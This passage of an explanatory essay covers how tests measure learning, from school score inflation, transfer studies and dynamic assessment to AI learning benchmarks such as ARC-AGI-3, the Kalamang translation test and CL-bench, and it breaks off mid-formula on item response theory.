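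Accountability can produce real gains as well as inflation. In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (2011), Dee and Jacob estimated that the federal law requiring every state to test its pupils annually raised fourth graders' maths scores on NAEP by about 0.2 standard deviations. They found no comparable gain in reading. A state's official scores can therefore contain both a real improvement and a good deal of inflation, and only a second test can separate the two.

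An audit can also exaggerate or understate inflation. It may exaggerate inflation if a state's curriculum emphasizes topics that NAEP covers lightly, because pupils may have learned things that NAEP doesn't measure. It will understate inflation if the second test resembles the first, because some of the coaching will help on both and the subtraction will remove only part of its effect. The old and new tests in the anonymous district were both conventional multiple-choice tests, so inflation there may have exceeded the six months found. Low effort matters less when researchers compare changes over time, because pupils have about as little reason to try on NAEP in one year as in another.

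Besides inflating scores, coaching can take time away from other learning. Lorrie Shepard, who worked on the 1991 study, argues in *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing*, in Issues in Science and Technology, that when tests covered only simple skills, teachers did not spend time on higher-order thinking. Pupils in such a school may do worse on the second test because they spent their lessons preparing for the first.

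### Whether learning transfers

An audit test is used to check whether learning carries over from one test to another in the same subject. Psychologists call the effect of earlier learning on performance or learning in a new situation *transfer*, and they have also looked for it between situations that are much less alike.

Around 1900, many educators believed that Latin and other demanding subjects trained the mind in general. Thorndike and Woodworth tested this kind of belief in 1901. *Rethinking Transfer*, a 1999 review by Bransford and Schwartz, describes one of the experiments, in which people practised estimating the areas of rectangles with feedback, then estimated the areas of circles and triangles. The practice did little to improve their estimates for the new shapes, and Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that there was no general skill of estimating area.

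Many later experiments had the same outcome. In a pair of studies, Gick and Holyoak had people read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. The researchers then asked them how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy healthy tissue. The doctor can aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Many readers did not think to apply the story by themselves, but a hint that it was relevant helped a great deal.

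In a 1993 review, the psychologist Douglas Detterman defined transfer as the degree to which people repeat a behaviour in a new situation. He concluded that "transfer is rare" and that its likelihood depends directly on how similar the new situation is to the original one. He thought that, by this definition, most studies had failed to find any transfer, and the rest had found it only by using generous criteria.

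Other experiments were more encouraging. In 1908 Charles Judd reported on children who threw darts at underwater targets, which are hard to hit because light bends at the surface. Bransford and Schwartz cite his work as evidence that people transfer more when they understand what they are doing than when they copy a fixed procedure. They also point out that some apparent failures of transfer occurred because the learners had never properly learned the original material.

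Bransford and Schwartz, however, object mainly to the tests. In nearly all of these experiments, people worked on the final problem alone, without books, feedback or a second try. They call this *sequestered problem solving*, by analogy with a jury kept away from outside information. It measures whether people can apply earlier learning directly. Employers, they argue, want new graduates who can learn the job from manuals, colleagues and their own mistakes, and don't expect them to know it already. They therefore propose to measure *preparation for future learning*, or how quickly and how well someone learns new material as a result of what they learned before.

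A study about eagles illustrates the difference. The experimenters asked fifth graders (aged about ten or eleven) and college students to plan how to save bald eagles from extinction in one state. Neither group had studied the subject. The college students wrote and spelled better, but their plans were no closer to adequate. None of them recognized, for example, that chicks fed by people might become attached to people, or that young eagles need to grow up in tall towers in the territory where they will settle. On this evidence, the extra years of education had contributed nothing useful.

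The experimenters then asked both groups what they would want to find out in order to design a good plan. The fifth graders asked mostly about individual eagles, such as how big they are and what they eat. The college students asked what kind of ecosystem supports eagles, what preys on the chicks, whether today's threats resemble the original ones, and which specialists each area would need. Bransford and Schwartz infer that the college students' knowledge of other parts of biology shaped their questions and would presumably help them learn about eagles.

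That last step is plausible, but nobody tested it. The experimenters did not give the two groups time and resources to research the problem and then compare their plans. College students are also older, and colleges select them partly for academic ability, so their better questions may partly reflect maturity or selection rather than schooling.

### An experiment with a lesson inside the test

Schwartz and Martin (2004), in *Inventing to Prepare for Future Learning*, ran the test that the eagle study lacked. Their students, ninth graders about fourteen or fifteen years old, were learning statistics, specifically how to compare scores from different distributions.

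Here is an invented example. Ana gets 85 on a history test where the class average is 75 and scores typically differ from the average by 5 points. Ben gets 90 on a biology test where the average is 84 and the typical difference is 6. Ben has the higher mark. But if $x$ is a student's mark, $m$ the class average and $d$ the typical difference, a fairer measure is

$$z = \frac{x - m}{d}$$

which gives Ana $(85-75)/5 = 2$ and Ben $(90-84)/6 = 1$. Relative to their classes, Ana did better.

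Some of the students received data and had to invent their own method of making such comparisons, without being told the correct one. Teachers taught the other students a method and had them practise it. Everyone then took a test that included a new problem of this type. For half of each group, a worked example earlier in the test explained a suitable method. Students who learned from the example could use that method on the new problem.

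The four groups gave acceptable solutions to the later problem at these rates:

| How the students had learned | Test without the example | Test with the example | Benefit of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented a method | 30.4% | 60.8% | +30.4 points |
| Learned a method and practised it | 32.0% | 29.2% | −2.8 points |

The quantity of interest is how much more the inventors gained from the example than the taught students did:

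$$(60.8 - 30.4) - (29.2 - 32.0) = 33.2 \text{ points}$$

When the test included a worked example, students who had tried to invent a method did about twice as well as students who had been taught one. An ordinary test would have had no worked example, and without it the scores were 30.4% and 32.0%, which would have suggested little difference between the groups. A school might reasonably have concluded that inventing was a waste of time, since most students don't come up with a correct method and a teacher can explain one in a few minutes.

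Without the example, the inventors could solve no more problems than the others, so the ordinary test had not missed an ability they already had. They were better prepared to learn from an explanation once they got one, perhaps because they had struggled with the same problem and could see which difficulty each step removed. The four percentages also fit another account, in which the taught students paid less attention to the example because they believed they already knew what to do.

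The 33.2-point difference is also weaker evidence than its size suggests, because its standard error would be about 19 points if each group had about two dozen students. The simpler comparison, between the two groups that received the example, is somewhat stronger evidence. That difference was 31.6 points and would have a standard error of about 14. Schwartz and Martin reported that they replicated the results in a second study, in which ordinary classroom teachers gave the lessons.

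### Sweller's objection and the later experiments

John Sweller, a psychologist who argues for explicit teaching, questioned the comparisons in this and similar studies because the inventors and the taught students differed in several ways rather than just one. The inventors had worked with specially chosen examples, which might have produced the effect by themselves. If so, a teacher could explain the method first, use the same examples for practice and get the same benefit.

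Schwartz, Chase and colleagues, in *Practicing Versus Inventing With Contrasting Cases* (2011), accept the objection. They addressed it with two experiments, on 128 and 120 eighth graders, in which all students worked on the same examples. In one worksheet, three companies transport clowns in buses of different sizes. The number of clowns per compartment is constant within each company but differs between companies. Half of the students read an explanation of density, with the formula, and then calculated each company's density. The others invented a "crowdedness index" that gave a single value for each company. Later worksheets covered popcorn machines, gold and racing cars, which also involve ratios, such as purity or speed.

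The day after the clown lesson, the students redrew the worksheet from memory. Later they solved ordinary word problems about density and speed, and a problem about trampolines, which the lessons had not mentioned. Describing a trampoline's stiffness also requires a ratio, of the number of people standing on it to how far it stretches.

| Measure | Experiment 1, invented | Experiment 1, taught first | Experiment 2, invented | Experiment 2, taught first |
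|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratios in the redrawn worksheet | 75.5% | 52.3% | 58.6% | 38.4% |
| Incidental details in the redrawn worksheet | 27.1% | 31.3% | 33.1% | 28.5% |
| Word problems | 70.1% | 75.2% | 64.8% | 66.4% |
| Use of ratios on the trampoline problem | 53.5% | 23.0% | 50.9% | 23.3% |

The students who were told the formula first missed the pattern that the worksheet was designed to show. Boredom alone does not explain this, because they remembered incidental details about as well as the students who invented an index. Some who were told the formula wrote it on their redrawn sheets, but they reproduced the ratios barely better than classmates who did not. On the trampoline problem, lower-achieving students who had invented an index (40.9%) did slightly better than higher-achieving students who had learned the formula first (32.9%).

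Both groups used the same examples, so the examples alone cannot explain the difference. But the experiments did not isolate a single cause. The inventors received no formula in advance and were told to look for one rule that fitted every case, and either could have helped. They also spent about ten minutes longer on the lessons and heard a lecture on ratios after the exercises, while the other group heard it near the start.

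The 2011 results also show that tests without resources do not always miss this kind of learning. None of the tests contained a lesson, and students solved the trampoline problem unaided, yet it revealed a difference that the word problems missed. A school may therefore be able to detect better preparation with an unfamiliar problem, without putting a lesson in the test.

Later studies disagree about whether problems should come before explanations. Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller, in *Problem-solving or Explicit Instruction*, taught primary school pupils about the energy efficiency of lights. In their first experiment, with 64 pupils, those who received the explanation first did better on problems like the ones in the lesson, but the order made no difference to transfer. Loibl, Tillema and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of contrasting cases during problem solving*, also found that students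 used the procedure more fluently when the explanation came first, and that delaying it did not improve their understanding of the concept.

In *When Problem-Solving Followed by Instruction Is Superior to the Traditional Tell-and-Practice Sequence* (2018), Schalk and colleagues report a classroom experiment with 213 ninth graders. As the title implies, they treat the advantage of problem-solving as conditional.

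The broadest evidence comes from *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (2021), a meta-analysis of 53 studies with 166 comparisons. Students who tackled problems first did better on average than those taught first, by about 0.36 standard deviations. Pupils in the second to fifth grades tended to do worse when they tackled problems first, which fits the result with the primary school pupils. Inventing may help only students who already know enough to make a sensible attempt.

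Most of this research is about which order of teaching works better. Far fewer studies have compared the same students' results on tests with and without a built-in lesson, so the case for including a lesson still depends heavily on the 2004 experiment.

### Testing, teaching and testing again

Schwartz and Martin included a lesson in a test to compare teaching methods. Psychologists had long used the same idea, called *dynamic assessment*, to assess individual children. Usually, an examiner tests a child, teaches her something relevant and tests her again. Bransford and Schwartz recommend this approach over static tests, which record only what a person can do at one moment.

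The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky gave the classic argument for testing children with help in the early 1930s. Suppose two children, working alone, solve problems at the level of a typical eight-year-old. With some help, such as a leading question or the first step of a solution, one can solve problems meant for twelve-year-olds, and the other only those meant for nine-year-olds. An ordinary test gives them the same score, yet a teacher should expect them to progress very differently. Vygotsky called the distance between what a child can do alone and with help the *zone of proximal development*, which is four years for the first child and one year for the second.

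In Israel, Reuven Feuerstein applied a similar idea to immigrant children who had done badly on conventional intelligence tests. He believed that many of them had lacked opportunities to learn rather than ability. In his Learning Potential Assessment Device, the examiner teaches during the test and adapts the teaching to the child. This can uncover abilities that a standard test misses, but two examiners may teach the same child differently and reach different results. The test also requires a trained adult for each child, often for several hours, while one teacher can supervise an ordinary exam for a whole class.

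Ann Brown and Joseph Campione gave up some of this flexibility to get comparable scores. They used a fixed series of hints, starting with a vague one and ending with the full solution, and counted how many each child needed. Two children who both fail a puzzle on their own would get the same score on an ordinary test, but the hint count distinguishes them if one needs two hints and the other needs seven.

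Robert Sternberg, Elena Grigorenko and their colleagues used the test-teach-retest form with schoolchildren near Bagamoyo in Tanzania. The children took reasoning tests, received a few minutes of instruction on each and took the tests again. Their scores rose on average, and the correlation between the first and second scores was only about 0.3. The researchers argued that a single unaided test is an unstable basis for judging children with little experience of such tests.

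There is a less favourable explanation. A low correlation also arises if the tests are unreliable, meaning that a child's score would vary a lot from one day to the next even if nobody taught her anything. The same problem affects the gain between the two tests, which many users of dynamic assessment treat as a measure of learning potential. If both tests have the same spread of scores and their errors are independent, the reliability of the gain is

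$$r_{\text{gain}} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(r_1 + r_2) - r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the reliabilities of the two tests and $r_{12}$ is the correlation between them. A reliability of 1 means that a score contains no random error, and 0 means that it contains nothing else.

If each test has a reliability of 0.8, which is respectable, and the two correlate at 0.7, the gain has a reliability of $(0.8-0.7)/0.3 = 0.33$, so about two thirds of the variation in children's gains is noise. Subtracting one score from the other removes most of what the tests have in common but keeps the errors of both. If the correlation is 0.3, as in Tanzania, the gain has a reliability of 0.71 when each test's is 0.8, but only 0.29 when each test's is 0.5. How much we can learn about individual children from the Tanzanian gains therefore depends on how reliable the tests were.

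Gains are also biased. A child who was distracted during the first test will probably improve on the second without having learned anything. A child who nearly got full marks has little room to improve. Practice alone also raises scores, which researchers can estimate with a comparison group that takes both tests without the teaching in between. The second score or the number of hints is often a safer way to judge an individual than the gain.

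Sternberg and Grigorenko's *Dynamic Testing* (2002) defends the approach but criticizes its supporters for collecting so little evidence on whether the results are reliable or predict anything. Children who do well with help tend to do well alone too, so a dynamic test is worth the extra effort only if it improves a forecast that already uses scores from a good ordinary test.

*The Predictive Validity of Dynamic Assessment* (Caffrey, Fuchs and Fuchs, 2008) reviewed 24 studies and found that dynamic tests predicted achievement better when examiners gave standardized help than when they adapted it to each child's answers. This is a problem for Feuerstein's method, whose main attraction is that it adapts. The tests also predicted achievement better for pupils with disabilities than for other pupils, perhaps because many pupils with disabilities score too low on ordinary tests for their scores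 to show differences between them.

Lynn Fuchs and colleagues (2008) directly tested the added value of dynamic assessment in *Dynamic Assessment of Algebraic Learning in Predicting Third Graders' Development of Mathematical Problem Solving*. In the autumn, 122 third graders took tests of language, reasoning, calculation and word problems. They also took a dynamic test, in which an examiner taught them simple algebra, usually new to third graders, and recorded how much help they needed. The researchers then randomly assigned them to 16 weeks of either conventional teaching on word problems or a programme that had worked in earlier trials.

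The kind of teaching pupils received was enough to explain their results on word problems close to what the programme had covered. Predicting their results on problems further from the lessons also required their language skills, earlier maths scores and dynamic test scores. The dynamic test added information that the other tests did not.

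## Tests of how well AI systems learn something new

Schwartz and Martin found a difference between two groups of students only when they put a lesson inside the test. Researchers can test AI systems in the same way. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) contrasts static tests, which measure what someone knows and can solve now, with dynamic tests, which require learning during the test. In a dynamic test, a tester sets a series of problems and gives feedback after each attempt. Dynamic tests of people are expensive and open to bias because the tester also has to teach, but Legg and Hutter expected that a program could test machines this way.

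Legg and Hutter connected intelligence with how quickly someone adapts, because a test's result depends on how long the subject has to learn. Someone may solve a hard problem immediately because they already have the right experience, or solve it with unlimited time by trying every possible answer.

### Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill

The AI researcher François Chollet built a definition on this idea in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that a developer can "buy" skill at almost any single task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice, so skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. In simplified form,

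$$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{skill} \times G}{P + E}$$

where $G$ is generalization difficulty, $P$ is the system's prior knowledge and $E$ is its experience with the task. The full formula also weights tasks by their value and allows for different courses of training.

All three quantities depend on *algorithmic complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a piece of data. A very short program can print a million zeros, but printing a million random digits takes a program about as long as the digits themselves. Chollet starts from the shortest program that performs the task well enough. $P$ is the share of the information in that program that the system already contains before starting the task. $E$ is the new, relevant information that the system receives during training, measured on the same scale. $G$ is the share that the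 untrained system and the simplest program that handles every training example do not provide together. If that simplest program also passes the final test, the task requires no generalization and $G$ is zero.

In an invented example, the shortest program for a task contains 1,000 bits, and two systems reach the same skill at the task. The first starts with 400 of the bits, gets 300 from training and has to work out the remaining 300 itself. The second starts with 800, gets 100 from training and has to work out the last 100. With skill set to 1, the first scores $0.3/(0.4+0.3) = 0.43$ and the second $0.1/(0.8+0.1) = 0.11$. By this definition, the first is almost four times as intelligent, although they perform equally well.

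Skill is easy to measure, but nobody can calculate $P$, $E$ or $G$ for a large language model. Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find the shortest program for arbitrary data, so a researcher who finds a short one usually can't rule out a shorter one. Calculating $P$ would also require knowing how much the model's billions of parameters shorten the program for each task, and everything the model learned in pretraining would count. $E$ has the same problem at every training step, because it depends on what was new to the model at that step. Calculating $G$ would require finding two shortest programs and knowing what the model contains.

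Chollet conceded that fully quantifying prior knowledge would generally be impractical. He recommended comparing only systems with similar priors and listing the priors that a test assumes. He also presented his definition of intelligence as a useful guide for research, not as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical dialogue about his proposal, doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is just efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it.

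### From coloured grids to games without instructions

Chollet's benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, is designed to hold prior knowledge and experience roughly constant instead of measuring them. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. In one task, a diagonal line grows across the grid and rebounds when it hits a red obstacle. The test-taker gets a new first grid and must produce the second exactly, including its size. Every task has its own rule, so memorizing one solution should not solve another task.

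The tasks assume only what psychologists call *core knowledge*, the basic expectations that people may be born with. Examples are that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, that small collections can be counted, and that shapes can be symmetrical or lie inside one another. The tasks use no words or learned symbols such as arrows. Chollet admitted that the tasks might not capture innate knowledge correctly, and that nobody had yet shown that success on them predicted success at anything else.

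ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the grids but required more steps of reasoning, such as applying several rules in sequence. People spend about 30 seconds on a task from the first version and 300 seconds on one from the second, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the third version from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded.

Version 3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. A model is told only that it is playing a game and should try to win. An easy first level introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Players are assumed to have core knowledge about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that act with a purpose.

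Legg and Hutter had warned, drawing on work with animals, that a test that doesn't explain its goal mixes up working out the task with being able to do it. ARC-AGI-3 mixes them deliberately, because its designers want to know whether a system can find a goal for itself. A low score therefore doesn't show whether a model misunderstood the game or understood it and played badly.

The designers used a practical version of Chollet's theory to keep the games distinct. They treated two games as too similar if one program could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. They also had ten members of the public try each game, and considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level.

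### Counting actions

ARC-AGI-3 scores how many actions a player needs, as a measure of how much experience it takes to learn the game. For each level a model completes,

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the model took and $h$ is the human baseline, roughly the median among first-time players who finished the level. A model can earn slightly more than full marks for beating the baseline, up to a cap, and gets nothing for a level it doesn't finish. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15.

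Suppose a model matches the baseline on the first level, needs twice as many actions on the second and four times as many on the third, and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.25 + 3 \times 0.0625}{15} = 11\%$$

although it finished three of the five levels.

ARC-AGI-3 penalizes wasted actions because a program can finish levels without learning much. In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) tested a search program on six games from an early preview of the benchmark. The program mapped the screens it had reached and worked through untried actions. Without any training, it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels, far more than the leading language models of the time.

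The score counts only moves in the game, so a model can think for any length of time between them without affecting its score. People also see a coloured picture, while models receive the grid as text. ARC Prize argues that the text format does not limit models' performance, because a model can play well from the same text when given the right strategy.

When ARC Prize says that humans solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people in ten finished each one, not that a typical person scores 100%. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, wrote that humans reliably score above 90%. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the official records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a lower human figure, but one would expect a low average from a squared penalty and many unfinished games.

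### How the scores rose

The best entry in the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Scores changed little until 2024, when a winning entry reached 53.5% with the help of test-time training, which trains a model further on each task's examples during the test. The 2025 competition used ARC-AGI-2, and the winner scored 24%. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

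Scores on version 3 rose within six months:

| Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3, official harness |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (at launch, March 2026) | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

The squared formula makes progress look steeper than it would if the benchmark counted completed levels. A model that cuts its actions on a level from four times the human number to two times raises its score on that level from 6% to 25%. The formula also made early scores look especially bad. The scoring rule changed soon after launch. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the original baseline was the second-best of ten players, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%.

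### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two very different results on the same hidden games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with a second one, called the Provider Adapter. Both are the best scores across several settings for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
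|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two harnesses differ in what the model retains between moves. In the Standard harness, it retains only the notes it writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning. When the record gets long, the adapter replaces older parts with a summary, a step called compaction.

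OpenAI had argued for these features in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each move from a list of past actions and brief notes. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

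In a response quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejected harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that any customer could use, provided that testers reported them along with the cost. The Provider Adapter falls into this second category, and ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

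The 62.7% score is the right one to compare with other models' scores on the Standard harness. It supports the claim that Astra is far better than Sol at these games under the same conditions. It is weaker evidence for comparing models from different companies, because the missing features may hurt a model more if its developer trained it to rely on them. The score is much too low as an estimate of what Astra can learn.

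The 99.9% is evidence that Astra, in the form customers can use and with its memory intact, learned nearly all the hidden games. With the reasoning setting at maximum, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. That is a strong result, since the players who set the baseline were also new to the games. But the run was expensive. If it covered the 55 games in the hidden set once, it cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

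Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these figures come from different harnesses, and acknowledges that TNW's first report made the same comparison. But the article's title overstates the harness's role. The same two features raised Sol's score to only 38.3%, on the easier public games, so better memory alone cannot explain Astra's score.

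TNW also notes that Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning off than in the Standard harness with reasoning at maximum. The effect of the reasoning setting is hard to interpret, though, because Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with a little. Perhaps without reasoning it did more of its thinking in its replies, which this harness preserves.

In a third test, Astra used a harness called PRO-LONG that let it run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find a route, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so this result measures the model and its software together.

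ARC Prize calls Astra meaningful progress towards generalization but does not claim that it has reached human-level general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action always has the same effect, whereas most work outside a benchmark is less orderly.

### Training for a public format

ARC Prize keeps most of the games secret, but the format is public, so a developer could still train on the test task by writing thousands of similar games.

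ARC Prize believes something like this happened with the first two versions. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it noticed that the model translated the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. ARC tasks use the same colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. *ARC-AGI-3* infers that ARC data is well represented in the model. That seems right, but it doesn't show that Google deliberately prepared the model for ARC, because the public tasks have been on the web since 2019 and ordinary pretraining could have included them.

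A developer can deliberately prepare a model for these tests by having it invent new grid tasks, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this cycle can produce millions of examples. In his original paper, Chollet recommended avoiding tasks for which people could generate new data at will. The team that won the 2025 competition openly used generated tasks to train a small model.

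ARC Prize changed several things in response. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones. The private games are harder and use mostly different mechanics. The official leaderboard leaves out scores on public games, since a program that replays recorded human moves can get 100% on them. It also excludes scores from harnesses made for the benchmark.

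Some evidence suggests that preparing for the public games helps little with the others. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while looking at three of the games. On a variant of one game, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. According to ARC Prize, a competitor for the 2026 prize also found that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the private ones.

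These safeguards mainly stop people from tuning a system to the 25 public games. They are less effective against a developer that trains on a wide range of games it invented. ARC Prize says it will discount such training as far as possible on its official leaderboard, but it cannot inspect what companies train on.

Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, can serve as a control for ARC-AGI-3 because it is similar but made by someone else. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, and the model scored about 20 times as high on ARC-AGI-3 as Opus 4.8. On Witness, it improved much less and tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored lower than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games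 of the same genre, though The Decoder adds that Witness results can't show what data Anthropic used.

If a model knows a game's rules before its first move, it is recognizing the game more than learning it. But the smaller gain on Witness is weak evidence of recognition by itself, because Witness and ARC-AGI-3 are scored differently and ARC-AGI-3 magnifies improvements. ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's lead to better logical reasoning, and recognition and reasoning could both partly explain it.

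Even a model trained on thousands of games would have to work out the rules of a new one, so Astra's score is good evidence that it can learn unfamiliar games of this kind. The score doesn't show whether it would learn an unfamiliar job as quickly.

### A language from one grammar book

ARC-AGI-3 does not directly measure how much a model learned, because it has no comparison with a model that lacked the chance to learn. Tests that supply written material make this comparison easy, because the tester can ask the model the same questions with and without the material and subtract the second score from the first.

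Suppose model A answers 70% of the questions correctly without the material and 80% with it, while model B answers 10% and 60% correctly. A has the higher final score, but B gained 50 points and A only 10. A also had less left to learn, so it helps to divide each gain by the largest possible gain. A achieved $10/30 = 33\%$ of its possible gain and B achieved $50/90 = 56\%$.

The best-known test of this type uses Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a linguist's grammar of several hundred pages, a word list and some translated sentences, and asked them to translate new sentences. They also tested the models with different parts of this material and with none of it.

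Each translation received a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short letter sequences it shared with a reference translation. The best models of the time scored 44.7 when translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who learned from the same material scored 51.6 and 57.0. Because only one person was tested, the comparison gives a rough idea of what the book can teach, not a reliable human average.

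In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Aycock and colleagues tested whether a model could read an explanation of grammar and apply it, as the earlier results seemed to show. They separated the book's explanations from its translated example sentences and tested each part individually. Almost all of the improvement in translation came from the example sentences. The results were much the same for Nepali and Guarani. A conventional translation model fine-tuned on the example sentences also did about as well as a language model that had the whole book.

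The models still learned something, since they translated better with the examples than without them. But they learned by using translated sentences as patterns, which is a narrower achievement than learning a language from a description of its rules. Comparing translations made with and without the book showed that it helped, but it took a second comparison to show which part of the book was responsible.

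Grammatical information was more useful for other tasks. A short summary of the language's features helped when Aycock and colleagues asked models to judge whether sentences were grammatical or to label the grammatical role of each part of a word. The explanations may therefore have contained plenty of usable information, little of which a model needed for translation once it had the examples.

### Learning from new documents and from experience

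Researchers at Tencent and Fudan University applied the idea to a wider range of material in CL-bench, published in February 2026. It has 500 sets of documents and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Some documents describe things that experts invented for the test, such as the laws of a fictional country, and others cover specialist or very recent subjects. A model passes a task only if it meets every criterion on a list.

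Ten leading models passed 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, passed 23.7%. When the researchers withheld the documents, GPT-5.1 passed fewer than 1% of the tasks they tried, so nearly all of its successes depended on the documents. The low scores are harder to interpret, because a model could fail a task by misunderstanding the new material or by understanding it well but missing one of many criteria. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-5.1, so the scores describe early 2026 better than late 2026.

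In games, a tester cannot simply take the material away, because the model learns by playing. The tester could instead start some runs on the last level. If a model that has played the earlier levels needs far fewer actions there than one that hasn't, it has learned something useful from them. The tester could also erase the model's memory between levels. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness accidentally did something similar by discarding Sol's reasoning, and Sol's score tripled when its reasoning was kept. But discarding the reasoning also interrupts a plan halfway through a level, so not all of the difference in score comes from learning.

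For each game, *ARC-AGI-3* estimates the fewest actions needed by someone who already knows the rules and compares this with the best results of first-time human players. The difference is the number of actions that even good players use to find out how the game works. The same calculation for a model would help show whether it used few actions because it learned the rules quickly or because it carried out a plan efficiently. A model that needed hardly any exploration might have recognized a familiar kind of game, as Opus 5 seems to have done on Witness.

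## Predicting success on tasks not yet tried

An insurance company can predict how well an AI system will handle next year's claims, which don't exist yet, by testing it on other tasks and estimating the abilities behind the results. Testing specialists have long made such predictions about people, and researchers now make them about AI models.

### Scores and later outcomes

*Predictive validity* is the correlation between a test score and a later outcome, such as an entrance exam score and university grades. Wang and colleagues want AI evaluators to adopt these methods, and they cite studies in which cognitive ability, self-esteem and hope predicted people's grades, and personality predicted their job satisfaction.

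The correlation looks weaker when only high scorers get the chance to produce an outcome. A university knows the later grades only of the applicants it admitted. Their exam scores differ little, so effort, health and luck account for more of the differences in their grades. Let $r$ be the correlation among all applicants, and let $k$ be the spread of scores among admitted applicants divided by the spread among all of them. If grades rise steadily with scores and scatter equally at every level, the correlation among admitted applicants is

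$$r' = \frac{rk}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2k^2}}$$

Suppose $r$ is 0.5 and scores follow a bell curve. If the university admits the top half, $k$ is 0.60 and the correlation drops to 0.33. If it admits the top tenth, $k$ is 0.41 and the correlation drops to 0.23. The exam is still as useful for choosing among applicants.

Benchmark scores may hardly predict which of the five best AI models will work best for a buyer, even if the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones very well. Correlations look stronger when a study includes both tiny and very large models, as the ranking of 61 models after equal practice did.

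Wang and colleagues suggest that if an AI system were excellent at communication, clinical reasoning and problem-solving, we could confidently predict its performance as a medical assistant without testing it on specific tasks. We would first need evidence that these abilities predict performance in that role for AI systems. As they point out, relationships found in people may not carry over. Fast thinking often goes with intelligence in people, but small models usually run faster than large ones without being more intelligent.

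### Ability and difficulty on one scale

*Item response theory* puts a test-taker's ability and a question's difficulty on the same scale. The probability of a correct answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-a(\theta - b))}$$

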